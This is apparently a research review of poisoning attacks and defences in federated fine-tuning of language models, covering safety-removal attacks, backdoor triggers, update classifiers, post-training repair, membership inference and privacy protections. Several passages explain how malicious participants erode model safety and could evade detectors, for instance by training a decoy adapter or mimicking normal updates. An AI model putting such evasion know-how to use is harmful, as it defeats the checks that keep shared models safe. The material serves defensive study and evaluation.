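Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, showed that malicious participants can mount an attack by following the normal training procedure on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. The attack doesn't require a trigger or any tampering with the adapters. The data are easy to get, because public safety datasets contain them and language models can generate more.

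The main experiments fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for 100 rounds with ten participants, three of them malicious. Each participant held 500 examples, and the server picked three participants at random each round. The honest participants held real chatbot conversations from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The harmful data came from BeaverTails, a public dataset on AI safety, or from a language model. The starting model had no safety training, so any caution it learned came from the conversations.

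Ye and colleagues measured safety on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. A keyword test counts answers that contain typical refusal phrases. MD-Judge, a language model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, is usually the stricter test. They measured usefulness by the score on the first turn of MT-Bench.

With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the attack cut the share of answers that MD-Judge considered safe from 66.2% to 26.0%. Usefulness hardly changed, falling from 4.19 to 4.14. In a test with WildChat, even one malicious participant in ten lowered the keyword score from 79.0% to 54.8%.

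### Why robust averaging did not help much

Older defences replace the average with a rule whose result a few extreme adapters cannot shift far. The median rule takes the middle value of each parameter, so values of 0.1, 0.2 and 5.0 give 0.2 instead of an average of 1.77. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Krum compares complete updates and keeps the one closest to its nearest neighbours. DnC finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes the updates that lie furthest along it.

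Each cell below gives the keyword score, the MD-Judge score and usefulness. The last three rows belong to a repair method described further down.

| Method | LMSYS-Chat, attacked with BeaverTails | WildChat, attacked with generated data |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain averaging | 82.9 / 66.2 / 4.19 | 79.0 / 43.3 / 4.75 |
| Plain averaging | 49.8 / 26.0 / 4.14 | 30.6 / 5.8 / 4.40 |
| Median | 48.7 / 23.9 / 3.88 | 40.0 / 10.2 / 4.10 |
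| Trimmed mean | 46.0 / 26.4 / 4.20 | 31.9 / 6.0 / 4.09 |
| Krum | 55.4 / 27.9 / 4.16 | 39.0 / 7.9 / 4.55 |
| DnC | 56.0 / 25.4 / 4.00 | 45.6 / 9.0 / 4.49 |
| Repair with public data | 68.7 / 44.2 / 4.11 | 50.4 / 13.3 / 4.61 |
| Repair with another model's data | 77.3 / 84.2 / 4.23 | 77.1 / 72.5 / 4.13 |
| Repair with the model's own data | 62.7 / 72.9 / 3.73 | 58.1 / 62.1 / 4.33 |

The abstract states that existing defences help by 4 points or less, which understates their benefit. DnC raised the keyword score by 15 points in the second column. But none of these defences raised the MD-Judge score by more than 5.4 points in any of the four main tests, and none brought scores close to those without an attack. Krum and DnC were also inconsistent. On the keyword test, they beat plain averaging by 17 and 21 points with two malicious participants, but did about 7 points worse than it with only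 one.

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to the similarity between honest and malicious participants' goals. Both teach the model to answer requests directly and in detail, but the malicious participants' requests are harmful. To check this explanation, they compared the updates of ten participants at round 100. Six held three kinds of ordinary data, and four held two kinds of harmful data. The malicious participants' updates were not similar enough to one another to form a separate group, and Krum gave zero weight to two honest participants.

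The design of the experiment probably also contributed. When the server picks three participants out of ten and three of the ten are malicious, at least two of the three adapters are malicious in about 18% of rounds, and they then determine the median. Krum's guarantee against even one malicious adapter requires at least five adapters in total, so it cannot hold with three. A group of hospitals that all train in every round would be a fairer test of these rules.

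### Repairing the finished model

Because comparing adapters worked poorly, Ye and colleagues proposed repairing the combined model after the last round instead. The server fine-tunes it for 500 steps on 1,000 examples. Some pair harmful requests with safe answers, and others pair ordinary requests with helpful answers so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. The server can take these examples from a public dataset or generate them with either another language model or the combined model itself.

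Data from another model worked best, raising the MD-Judge score to between 72.5% and 84.2% in the four main tests. The repair does not depend on an honest majority or on identifying the malicious participants. In the final version of the paper, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025) varied the share of malicious participants from 10% to 40%, and the keyword score after repair stayed between 74% and 82%. They also repeated the attack on Mistral 7B, where it lowered the keyword score from 89.8% to 45.8%, and repair brought it back to 89.0%.

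The examples added during repair give the model safety training it never had, so these results don't imply that repair removed the effects of the attack. When Ye and colleagues applied the same repair to an unattacked WildChat model, its MD-Judge score rose from 43.3% to 74.6%. A filter that excluded every malicious participant would probably have reached only about 43%, so the comparison favours repair over filtering.

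That test also shows most clearly how much repair reduces usefulness, which fell from 4.75 to 4.24. In the attacked models, the change ranged from a loss of 0.27 to a gain of 0.09. Differences of that size may be noise, since the six robust averaging rules scored anywhere from 3.71 to 4.14 on one pair of datasets. Repair with the unattacked model's own data reduced usefulness less, to 4.65, with an MD-Judge score of 69.6%. Ye and colleagues did not measure how often a repaired model refuses legitimate questions, which a hospital would need to know before adopting the method.

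The repair takes more training than the paper's phrase "a few steps" suggests. Over 100 rounds of ten local steps, the shared model goes through the equivalent of 1,000 consecutive steps, and the repair adds another 500. Shorter repairs also helped. Ye and colleagues tried between 100 and 500 steps with the model's own data, and even the least effective repair with WildChat and BeaverTails raised the MD-Judge score from 12.3% to 41.7%. Other methods edit the weights directly. *TRACE* (2026), which is about repairing models after users have fine-tuned them, describes some that add a prepared "safety patch" and others that suppress the parts of an update that affect safety.

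Repair corrects only the behaviour that its examples cover. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) shows that malicious participants can instead make a shared model refuse chosen topics. A test that counts refusals as safe would not detect this, and more training on refusals would not correct it. Such training would probably not correct false medical facts either.

### A classifier trained to recognise malicious adapters

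Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion about comparing adapters. Before federated training begins, the server simulates it with honest and malicious participants and labels the resulting adapter updates. It then trains a small classifier on them. The input x is the change in the first layer's B matrices, scaled to length 1, and the estimated probability that an update is malicious is

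s = σ(a·x + c)

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss, and training sets a and c. Scaling x means that the classifier considers only the direction of the change.

The server uses s to reduce a participant's weight in the average. There are three versions:

- The final-adapter version classifies the adapter that the participant returns.
- The step version classifies the adapter after each of the ten local training steps.
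- The second-adapter version has each participant train an additional adapter that serves only for detection.

If most participants in a round look malicious, the server can skip the round.

Tao and colleagues used the same four data sources as Ye and colleagues, and again had ten participants, three of whom trained in each round. They tested two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives MD-Judge scores with three malicious participants. FLAME is a standard defence that groups similar updates, limits their size and adds noise.

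| Method | Llama, LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails | Llama, WildChat and generated data | Qwen, LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails | Qwen, WildChat and generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain averaging | 75.8 | 52.7 | 96.2 | 95.8 |
| Plain averaging | 14.8 | 5.8 | 44.2 | 26.4 |
| DnC | 16.9 | 5.0 | 67.1 | 60.6 |
| FLAME | 18.5 | 5.6 | 61.2 | 62.3 |
| Classifier, final adapter | 66.0 | 55.8 | 56.7 | 95.8 |
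| Classifier, each step | 76.4 | 52.5 | 58.5 | 95.4 |
| Classifier, second adapter | 77.1 | 51.4 | 96.9 | 96.4 |

The second-adapter version restored safety to roughly its no-attack level in all four columns. The other two versions did so on Llama, apart from one lower score, but in the third column DnC and FLAME beat them both. The standard rules recovered almost none of the lost safety on Llama but a good part of it on Qwen, so Ye and colleagues' finding about robust averaging depends on the model.

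Tao and colleagues also varied the share of malicious participants from 20% to 50%. With Llama, LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, plain averaging's score fell from 20.8% to 7.7%, while the second-adapter version's stayed between 75% and 77%. The classifier does not rely on a majority, so it can still work when half the participants are malicious. On WildChat and BeaverTails, the second-adapter version scored 41.5% with half the participants malicious, compared with 53.9% without an attack, perhaps because only half as many honest conversations remained.

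The detection rates are high but rest on much less independent evidence than they appear to. On Llama, the final-adapter version caught every malicious adapter and wrongly flagged between 2.5% and 17.2% of honest ones. The second-adapter version caught at least 99% of malicious steps and wrongly flagged at most 0.6% of honest ones. These percentages match counts from 60 participant updates, three in each of the first 20 rounds, and each test had only two to five malicious participants.

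### How both findings can be true

Ye and colleagues compared whole updates with one another, without knowing in advance what a malicious one looks like. Tao and colleagues trained their classifier on labelled malicious and benign examples, so it could learn a small difference that a general comparison misses.

Suppose each update is a random vector of length 10 in a space of 10,000 parameters, plus a component along one fixed direction that is +1 for malicious participants and −1 for honest ones. This component changes the cosine similarity of two updates, a measure of how far they point the same way, by only 0.01, about as much as chance does. But a classifier given that direction can measure the component with a random error of about 0.1, so it rarely makes a mistake.

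Timing probably matters as well. Ye and colleagues compared updates at round 100. Tao and colleagues trained their classifier on updates from the first ten rounds and found that its precision falls in later rounds, so they fix the weights from the final-adapter and step versions after round 20. Malicious and honest updates may differ less in late rounds, as they do with backdoors. The honest participants in Ye and colleagues' comparison also held three kinds of data, which makes a malicious group harder to pick out than when all honest participants draw on one collection.

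### What the classifier has not faced

The test examples were new to the classifier, but they came from the same four collections as its training examples. It may therefore have learned to distinguish BeaverTails from WildChat, using differences such as style and length, rather than harmful training from harmless training. Researchers could check this by training it without BeaverTails and testing whether it catches participants who use that data. They could also give honest participants the BeaverTails requests with safe answers. Without such tests, it is unclear how the classifier would treat a hospital whose records resemble neither BeaverTails nor WildChat.

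In the final-adapter version, a wrong decision could also last, because the server stops updating each participant's security factor after 20 rounds. The factor is about 0.99 for a participant with s = 0 and 0.13 for one with s = 1, so an honest specialist whose adapters look suspicious in those rounds would have little influence for the remaining 80. The server multiplies the factor by the participant's number of examples. If it relies on the participant's own count, a malicious participant could offset the penalty by exaggerating that count, though a cap would limit this.

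The best version again requires the server to trust participants. They produce the second adapter, and the server never averages it, so a malicious participant could train it on harmless data and the other adapter on harmful data. The step version also relies on intermediate adapters from the participant. Only the final-adapter version examines exactly what the server averages, but it has the weakest result in the third column, at 56.7% compared with 96.2% without an attack.

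Tao and colleagues did not test the classifier against attackers who adapt to it. They acknowledge that it needs the same starting adapter as in the simulation and may need retraining for a different base model. In their measurements, training time rose only from 155 to 160 minutes, but the second adapter doubled memory use to 41 gigabytes.

*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need labelled examples of attacks. It compares each participant's changes to the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a model, with a record of past updates. If the participants fall into two groups, the server keeps the one that deviates less. In tests with 200 participants, 40% of whom trained on wrong words, the method gave lower perplexity than six alternatives. But the models were small and trained from scratch, and wrong words are probably easier to detect than fluent harmful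 answers. The method also assumes that attackers are a minority and don't imitate normal changes.

That assumption may not hold for long. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) already considers attackers who keep their adapters close to the shared model to avoid detection. (Byzantine is the field's word for participants who may behave arbitrarily.)

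Sharing a trigger can make attackers more successful but also easier to find. Dogani and colleagues found that three attackers with the same trigger reached 83% attack success by round 5, while three with different triggers averaged 33% by round 10. But shared triggers also tend to change the same adapter parameters, and *IndexGuard* uses this overlap to find the attackers. It has participants report only which parameters changed most, so it can work when encryption hides the values. Its basic version, however, assumes that participants report truthfully.

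### Filtering examples, filtering updates and repairing the model

The three kinds of defence fail in different places:

| Defence | What it can catch | What it misses | Good data it wastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example filter at each participant | Errors and poison that honest participants hold | Anything a dishonest participant chooses to train on | Good examples that the filter flags by mistake |
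| Update filter at the server | Participants whose adapters look malicious | Poison spread over everyone, and adapters made to look normal | All the good examples of each participant it excludes |
| Repair after training | Known bad behaviour, whoever caused it | Unknown triggers and false facts | None directly, but retraining may weaken what good examples taught |

Suppose four of ten hospitals each have 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. An update filter that excludes all four hospitals removes 400 bad examples and 3,600 good ones. An example filter that finds all the poisoned examples but is wrong about half of what it flags removes only 400 good ones. If the four hospitals had trained entirely on harmful data, as the malicious participants in Ye and colleagues' tests did, excluding them would remove no good examples.

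An operator can combine the defences because they act at different times. The example filter runs before training, the update filter runs in each round, and repair comes last, since further rounds could bring the harmful behaviour back. Ye and colleagues tried repair after plain averaging and after six robust rules. The final MD-Judge score was 84.2% with plain averaging and between 82.3% and 88.1% with the robust rules, so these update filters added little once the server had repaired the model. Nobody seems to have tested repair together with the Safe-FedLLM classifier.

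The evidence for combining the two filters is better. In the ProtegoFed study, Zhao and colleagues tested FreqFed, an update filter that groups adapters by their frequency components. When every participant held some poisoned data, FreqFed alone did no better than Krum. They then added FreqFed to ProtegoFed in the test where some participants skip the example filter. When 40% of participants skipped that filter, adding FreqFed cut ProtegoFed's attack success rate from 40.29% to zero.

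The likely reason is that the example filter makes malicious adapters easier for the update filter to distinguish. Once honest participants have removed their poisoned examples, only the malicious adapters still contain the backdoor. Like the other ProtegoFed tests, this one had no specialist hospitals, whose adapters FreqFed might mistake for malicious ones. Repairing the model afterwards might not remove a backdoor the filters missed, since earlier work cited by Dogani and colleagues found that backdoors can survive further fine-tuning.

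## What the selection process reveals about private data

In all of these methods the records stay on the hospital's machines, but numbers computed from them do not, and those numbers can disclose something about the records. An ordinary adapter update already carries this risk. Some selection methods also send more than the update:

| Method | What participants add to the update | What this could disclose | Evidence |
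|---|---|---|---|
| FedDQC, FedDetox | Nothing | Nothing extra | Demonstrated attacks on updates themselves |
| CLUES | A score for every example | Share of bad records, presence of a known record | Demonstrated for scores in a related setting |
| FedHDS | Two numbers per cluster and a count, every round | Rough number of subjects | Possible only |
| ProtegoFed | One averaged gradient, before training | Presence of a known record | Possible only |
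| Weighting by surviving examples | One count | Share of rejected records | Follows directly if the original count is known |

### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a training set contained a particular record. The attacker must already have the record's text, but can still learn something new. For example, an insurer with a copy of a patient's letter could find out that an HIV clinic trained a model on it.

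*Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ProjRes, an attack that a curious server could run on the gradients from a single round. It relies on the fact that every row of a linear layer's weight gradient is a weighted sum of the vectors that entered the layer. Suppose two tokens entered as (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). In any weighted sum of these vectors, the third number equals the first plus the second. The server runs a candidate text through the model and measures the distance from its vector to the nearest such sum by adding up the absolute differences. The vector (1, 0, 1) has a distance of 0, and (1, 0, 0) has a distance of 1. A vector from outside the batch, such as (2, 3, 5), can also have a distance of 0, but this is very unlikely when vectors have thousands of entries and the batch has far fewer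 tokens.

Deng and colleagues tested the ProjRes attack with 30 participants, batches of 16 texts, four models and four datasets. They measured success by AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so random guessing scores 0.5. ProjRes scored between 0.731 and 1.000. It scored 1.000 with all four models on two datasets of short sentences and did worst on film reviews, which are longer and put more tokens in each batch. None of the seven older attacks they tested scored above 0.748.

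These results probably overstate the danger to the systems in this report. In the experiments, the server receives the gradient of one batch, but a hospital usually takes several training steps before sending anything, often with AdamW, whose scaling disturbs the weighted sums. Deng and colleagues also used a LoRA adapter of rank 2,560 on the largest model. The input matrix of a rank-16 adapter gives the server at most 16 directions, too few to contain the vectors of several hundred tokens. At least in the measurements of resource use, the two largest models ran with only their first two layers.

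Selecting data changes what a successful attack discloses. A positive result means that the hospital holds the record and that the record passed the filter. A negative result no longer suggests that the hospital doesn't hold the record. Selection also exposes fewer records, but may expose each one more because fewer examples share an update.

Deng and colleagues tried two simple protections on BERT-Base, a small model, using a test of classifying sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. One adds random noise to the gradient, and the other sends only the gradient's largest entries.

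| Protection | Attack AUC, batches of 16 | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 91.2% |
| Noise of 0.01 | 0.863 | 84.1% |
| Noise of 0.1 | 0.524 | 51.0% |
| Largest 30% of entries | 0.694 | 90.7% |
| Largest 1% of entries | 0.537 | 87.6% |

Noise of 0.1 stopped the attack almost completely, but it also reduced the model to guessing. The paper's abstract nonetheless describes the attack as effective even under strong differential privacy, which protects data by adding noise (explained below). Sending 1% of the entries looks like a much better trade-off at this batch size, though with one example per batch the attack still reached 0.730.

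*FISGuard* (Jiang and Shen, 2026) proposes a defence against this attack. In LoRA's product BA, the matrix A multiplies the input first. Before training, the server runs 2,000 public examples through the model, finds the r directions in which their vectors vary most, and fixes A to those directions. Participants then train and send only B. If A keeps only the first two numbers in the earlier example, the tokens become (1, 0) and (0, 1). Weighted sums of these include every pair of numbers, so every candidate has a distance of 0, whether or not the hospital trained on it. Jiang and Shen prove that this happens whenever the gradient of B has rank r, which requires at least r independent token vectors in the update.

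FISGuard was tested in 12 combinations of dataset, model and adapter type, again with 30 participants. The attack's AUC fell to about 0.5 in most of them, and accuracy stayed close to that of the unprotected model. The larger of the two models, GPT-2 Large, has only 762 million parameters, and all the tasks were classification. The proof covers only the ProjRes score, so a different attack on B might still succeed.

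Fixing A also removes the averaging error described at the start of this report, because when all participants share A, averaging their B matrices is the same as averaging the products of B and A. But the public data determine which directions the adapter can use. If they contain nothing like a specialist hospital's records, A may discard what that hospital needs.

Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* that a single malicious participant can make a shared model leak other participants' data.

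### What scores, centres and counts add

In the federated version of CLUES, the server has the validation examples and the shared model, so it could test whether a hospital holds a particular record by scoring the record itself and looking for that score in the hospital's list. Suppose a hospital reports 1,000 scores between −1 and 1. With six decimal places there are about two million possible values, so a record the hospital doesn't hold would match a score by chance about once in 2,000 tries. With two decimal places there are only about 200 values, so almost any record would match. Rounding the scores would therefore make the test much less informative. If each hospital scores its data with its own fine-tuned model, the server would also need that model's checkpoints.

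This attack on CLUES is only a possibility, but *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated leaks from scores in a related setting, where private images were used only to choose public images for training a model. One method scored each public image by its similarity to the nearest private image, and another averaged gradient-based scores over all the private images. In a test with 1,000 private images, the attacks identified 98.4% of the images used for selection using the similarity scores and all of them using the averaged scores, while wrongly flagging 1% of the images not used.

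Averages can leak this much because the attacker knows what each candidate image would contribute to every score. Each public image supplies one equation, and with millions of them the attacker can work out which candidates were in the private set. Averaging over a much larger private set hid almost everything, so a small hospital would be at greater risk than a large one. The similarity method still leaked after the most exposed images were removed. A hospital that uses its records to rank public text would face a similar risk.

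Servers often don't need the list of scores. An anchor threshold requires no scores from participants, although Zhao and colleagues also say that the server aggregates them in their 2024 study with twenty participants. To remove the worst 40% of the pooled data, the server would only need to know how many scores fall in each of, say, fifty ranges.

FedHDS sends the server cluster centres instead. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that these give the server more information than standard federated learning does, and offer an option to scale the centres to between −1 and 1 and add noise. The method still performed well with a noise variance of 0.1 (a standard deviation of 0.32), which is large on that scale. This fits the earlier suspicion that the server gets little use from the centres' positions. If so, the positions also reveal little, apart from the number of clusters.

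ProtegoFed's centre contains much more information. Its frequency transform is reversible, so the server can recover the average gradient of the hospital's main cluster. Zhao and colleagues designed ProtegoFed to send an average because earlier work had reconstructed examples from gradients, but averaging does not guarantee privacy. ProjRes itself would probably fail here for the same reason that FISGuard works, because the centre comes from a B matrix that receives each input as only four numbers.

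Averages reveal the most about a record when a hospital sends them both before and after adding it. If the average of some quantity is 0.50 over 100 records and 0.51 after the hospital adds one more, the new record's value must be 101 × 0.51 − 100 × 0.50 = 1.51. Repeated counts can also expose information about a single record. If a hospital known to hold 8,000 records reports that 1,600 survived selection, it reveals that it rejected 80% of its data, which is embarrassing for the hospital but reveals nothing about any particular patient. If the count rises to 1,601 the day after a known patient's record arrives, that patient's record was probably kept.

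### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the participants' updates without seeing any single one. Suppose three hospitals want to add up the values 4, 7 and 1. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one hospital adds and the other subtracts:

| Hospital | True value | Masks | What the server sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +20, +9 | 33 |
| B | 7 | −20, +3 | −10 |
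| C | 1 | −9, −3 | −11 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Real systems draw the masks from a range so large that a masked value reveals nothing, and they need a way to cancel the masks of a hospital that drops out. Hospitals can also hide their example counts. Each hospital multiplies its update by its count, masks the result and the count, and sends them separately. The server divides the sum of the multiplied updates by the sum of the counts.

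Deng and colleagues consider secure aggregation impractical for language models because of its overhead, and did not test it. That seems too pessimistic for adapters. With twenty hospitals, each would add 19 masks to perhaps eight million numbers, which is little work compared with training the model.

The sum of the hospitals' updates can still leak private information. In a group of two, either hospital can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's. ProjRes might also work on a sum, since its AUC on the wide LoRA adapter was still 0.958 with 1,024 examples in a batch. The server would then learn that some hospital trained on the record, but not which one.

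### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can change what an observer sees. For two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set of outputs, it requires

P(output | D) ≤ e^ε P(output | D′) + δ

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. With ε = 1, adding an example can make an output at most about 2.7 times as probable, leaving δ aside. With ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, so the formal promise is weak.

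In training, participants usually achieve this by clipping each example's gradient to a maximum length and adding noise to the total. Suppose a model has one parameter and four examples have gradients of 0.5, 0.8, 0.3 and 6. Clipping to a maximum of 1 reduces the total from 7.6 to 2.6. Without the fourth example, the clipped total would be 1.6. If the hospital adds bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the server receives 2.1, totals of 1.6 and 2.6 are equally plausible.

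Noise often protects private data better in practice than the formal guarantee implies. Wahdany and colleagues added noise to both of their selection methods. At ε = 100, where the guarantee is practically meaningless, the share of private images identified fell from 98.4% to 5.4% for the similarity method and from 100% to 33.2% for averaged gradients. At ε = 10, the shares were 1.1% and 1.7%, close to the 1% expected from guessing. These figures come from particular attacks, and a better attack could identify more images.

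### Can either be added "seamlessly"?

Zhao and colleagues (2024) write that they can "seamlessly integrate" either protection into their pipeline, but they report no test. The claim is nearly right for secure aggregation, because each hospital filters its own data and the server needs only the sum of the updates. The same is true of FedDQC and FedDetox, and of repairing the finished model.

Methods in which the server compares participants require information from each one. Update classifiers, Krum and weights based on trusted examples require individual updates, while FedHDS and ProtegoFed require individual cluster centres. The operator therefore has to choose between hiding each hospital's update and checking it. IndexGuard partly avoids this choice because it requires only lists of the parameters that changed most, but those lists also disclose some information.

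Differential privacy is harder to combine with data selection, because its guarantee has to cover the selection as well as the training. Clipping limits an example's effect on training, but not its effect on which other examples are selected. If a filter scores each example separately, using a model and cut-off that are already public, adding one record changes the training set by at most one record. But in FedHDS, a new record can shift the clusters and change several of the selected examples, and in CLUES it can change the model that scores every example.

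*Selective Pre-training for Private Fine-tuning* (2023) handles this by including the privacy loss from selection in the total. In the simplest accounting, the losses add, so selecting with ε = 1 and training with ε = 3 gives a total of ε = 4.

Adding noise to the scores makes the filter less accurate. In the earlier example, a matching answer had an IRA score of 1.20 and a swapped one −0.10. With a cut-off halfway between them and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the filter would misclassify about 26% of each kind. Scores that never leave the hospital don't need this noise if the training that follows has its own privacy protection and the filter treats each example separately.

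Strict selection also makes the training noise more harmful. If 1,000 examples each contribute 0.3 to the total gradient, the total is 300 and noise of 1 is negligible. If a coverage method keeps only 15 of them, the total falls to 4.5, and the same noise is more than a fifth of it.

Clipping limits the influence of any single example with an unusually large gradient, whether it is a wrong answer or a correct answer about a rare disease. It is also a poor defence against poisoned data, because the privacy guarantee weakens as the number of examples grows. At ε = 1, the factor for 20 coordinated examples is e²⁰, or almost 500 million. Noise can even help an attacker, because it may interfere with detecting malicious updates, according to earlier work cited by Jiang and Shen.

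### Proving that a participant ran the filter

Hiding the updates makes the server rely more on the participants' word that they filtered their data. Two technologies could in principle let participants prove that they did, but none of the selection experiments described in this report used either.

A cryptographic proof would let a hospital show that it computed its scores correctly without revealing the records, but producing the proof takes far more computation than the scoring itself. A model with seven billion parameters performs roughly seven billion multiplications per token. Scoring 1,000 answers of 300 tokens each, once with the question and once without, therefore takes more than four quadrillion multiplications, not counting those for the question tokens. Proving all of them is unlikely to be practical for a hospital at present. Proofs are more realistic for FedDetox's classifier,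 which is about 280 times smaller.

The proof would also have to show that the participant trained on the filtered data. Otherwise a dishonest participant could prove that it filtered one dataset and then train on another. Proving the training steps as well would take much more computation.

Trusted hardware is more practical for large models. A processor runs the code in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot alter, then signs a statement identifying the program that ran. If scoring and training both happen there, the signed statement can also cover the finished adapter. Some recent data-centre graphics processors support this with a moderate slowdown, so a well-equipped hospital could use it. The protected areas in phones are generally too small for a language model. Everyone must also trust the manufacturer, and the protection can fail if someone finds a flaw in the chip.

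Neither technology can show that the records are genuine. A participant can invent fluent false answers, run the required filter on them honestly and obtain a valid proof. The server would still need to check the updates, and trusted hardware could help with that too. If the server combined updates inside a protected area, a classifier there could inspect each one while the operator saw only the average.

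## Testing whether the selection worked

Proof that a hospital ran a filter doesn't show whether the filter helped. To find out, the operator should check which examples the filter keeps, test the model trained on them, and then compare that model with models trained in simpler ways. A disappointing final score is hard to explain without the earlier checks.

### Start with planted defects

Each hospital can damage a known share of its doctor-approved examples and run the filter on the mixture. Suppose it damages 400 of 1,000 examples, and the filter keeps 570 good ones and 130 bad ones. Precision is 570/700, or 81%, recall is 570/600, or 95%, and accuracy is 840/1,000, or 84%. The baseline is keeping everything, which would give 60% precision, 100% recall and 60% accuracy. Accuracy is nearly useless when defects are rare, because keeping everything would be 95% accurate if only 5% of the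 examples were bad.

The operator needs these figures separately for each hospital and each type of defect. If recall is 99% at nine hospitals of equal size and 20% at the tenth, overall recall is still 91%.

Selecting a higher share of good data doesn't guarantee a better model. In the FedDQC experiments, 93% of the data selected by one filter was good, compared with 50% for another, but models trained on the two sets in random order performed equally well.

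### Test more than the task

The trained model needs at least four tests: the task itself, general knowledge, refusals and attack success. A good score on one test can hide a large loss on another. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on 326,000 examples chosen by IFD. The model scored 57.4 on a chat benchmark, compared with 43.2 for one trained on a random selection balanced across sources. On a reading test, it scored 17.0, compared with 87.9 for the random selection. Han and Huang also found that IFD beat another selection method on a chat benchmark but did worse on a reasoning benchmark.

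The operator should test refusals even when nobody has planted anything harmful in the data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning made models substantially more harmful in every case it examined. The operator should compare the refusals of the model trained on the selected data with those of the starting model and a model trained on the unfiltered data, and count how often the model refuses legitimate medical questions.

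To measure attack success, the tester plants a trigger and counts how often it works. Zero successes in 200 attempts is encouraging, but a true success rate of 1.5% would still produce that result about one time in twenty. The test also covers only the triggers the tester thought of.

### What each comparison rules out

| Compare the filtered model with | What this can rule out |
|---|---|
| The starting model, with no fine-tuning | That fine-tuning did nothing or did harm |
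| A model trained on all the data | That the filter made no difference |
| A model trained only on the known good examples | That a low score is the filter's fault, if this model also scores low |
| A model trained on a random subset of equal size | That any smaller dataset would have worked as well |

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers often leave the starting model out of their comparisons. It also found that in some settings, even the strongest selection methods did not improve on that model.

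The random subset must also get the same training budget. Three passes over 1,000 examples process 3,000 examples, while three passes over the 600 that a filter keeps process only 1,800. If the model was overfitting, the shorter run could explain the whole gain.

In collaborative training, the random subset should also match the number of examples the filter keeps at each hospital. If a filter keeps 20% of one hospital's data and 90% of another's, it changes each hospital's weight in the average as well as which examples are used. A random subset with the same counts gives the hospitals the same weights, so any remaining difference in results comes from which examples the filter chose.

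Du and colleagues did not compare FedDQC with a random subset of the data, so part of its gain on the real conversations in Fed-WildChat could come from training on only 70% of the data. This seems unlikely to explain much of the gain, because two other filters also kept 70% and did slightly worse than no filter. The CLUES experiments don't include a random subset either.

Chen and colleagues included a random-selection baseline in their tests of LOOM. With Llama 3.1 8B, training on a random half of each batch scored 52.6, compared with 54.2 for whole batches, so a smaller dataset alone cannot explain LOOM's gain.

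### Random subsets are hard to beat

Several large studies have found that well-known selection methods do no better than random selection. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested methods that use the model's own scores, including IFD, on one collection of over a million examples and another of about 440,000. Almost none significantly outperformed random selection. The same methods can produce gains on small collections, so they may still help hospitals with a few thousand records each.

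Ivison and colleagues tested a wider range of methods. The table shows Llama 2 7B's average score over seven tests after fine-tuning. The first two columns are for 10,000 examples chosen separately for each test, and the last is for 326,000 examples chosen for all seven together.

| Selection | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
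| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | – | – |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

RDS+ chooses examples whose hidden states resemble those of sample questions from the target tasks. It clearly outperformed random selection, but it requires those sample questions, and it was worth the extra computation only when selecting about 326,000 examples or more. The scores for random selection are averages over three runs, while the others come from single runs.

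Nayak and colleagues found that targeted methods usually beat random selection when choosing a few hundred examples, but the advantage shrank as the number grew towards 10,000. The best method also changed when they drew examples from a different collection. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) is more favourable to selection. It reports lower test loss with selected data than with random subsets, and a small gain even when the training pool and the target data came from the same collection.

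Random subsets may do well because they include a bit of everything. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, compared random selection with five scores that favour difficult examples, using Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three multiple-choice tasks. Random selection was often as good or better. To measure coverage, they grouped the examples into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the full data, P, with its share of the selected data, Q:

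JSD = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

If three subjects make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data but 80%, 20% and 0% of a filter's selection, the divergence is 0.09. It would be zero if the shares matched. Random subsets always had the lowest divergence, and across the tasks and models, the correlation between divergence and accuracy was between −0.71 and −0.90. An operator can also use divergence to check whether a filter is removing a subject, ideally by comparing the selection with the known good examples rather than with all the data.

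These studies used mostly sound collections, so they don't show that hospitals with damaged records should select at random. If half the data is swapped, about half of a random subset will be swapped too. The studies matter most for ordinary data such as Fed-WildChat, where nobody knows how much is bad.

### How large a gap has to be

The standard error of an average over n questions is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the individual scores. For scores between 0 and 1, s is at most about 0.5, so the standard error over 200 questions is at most 0.035. The difference between two models tested on separate sets of 200 questions has a standard error of up to 0.05.

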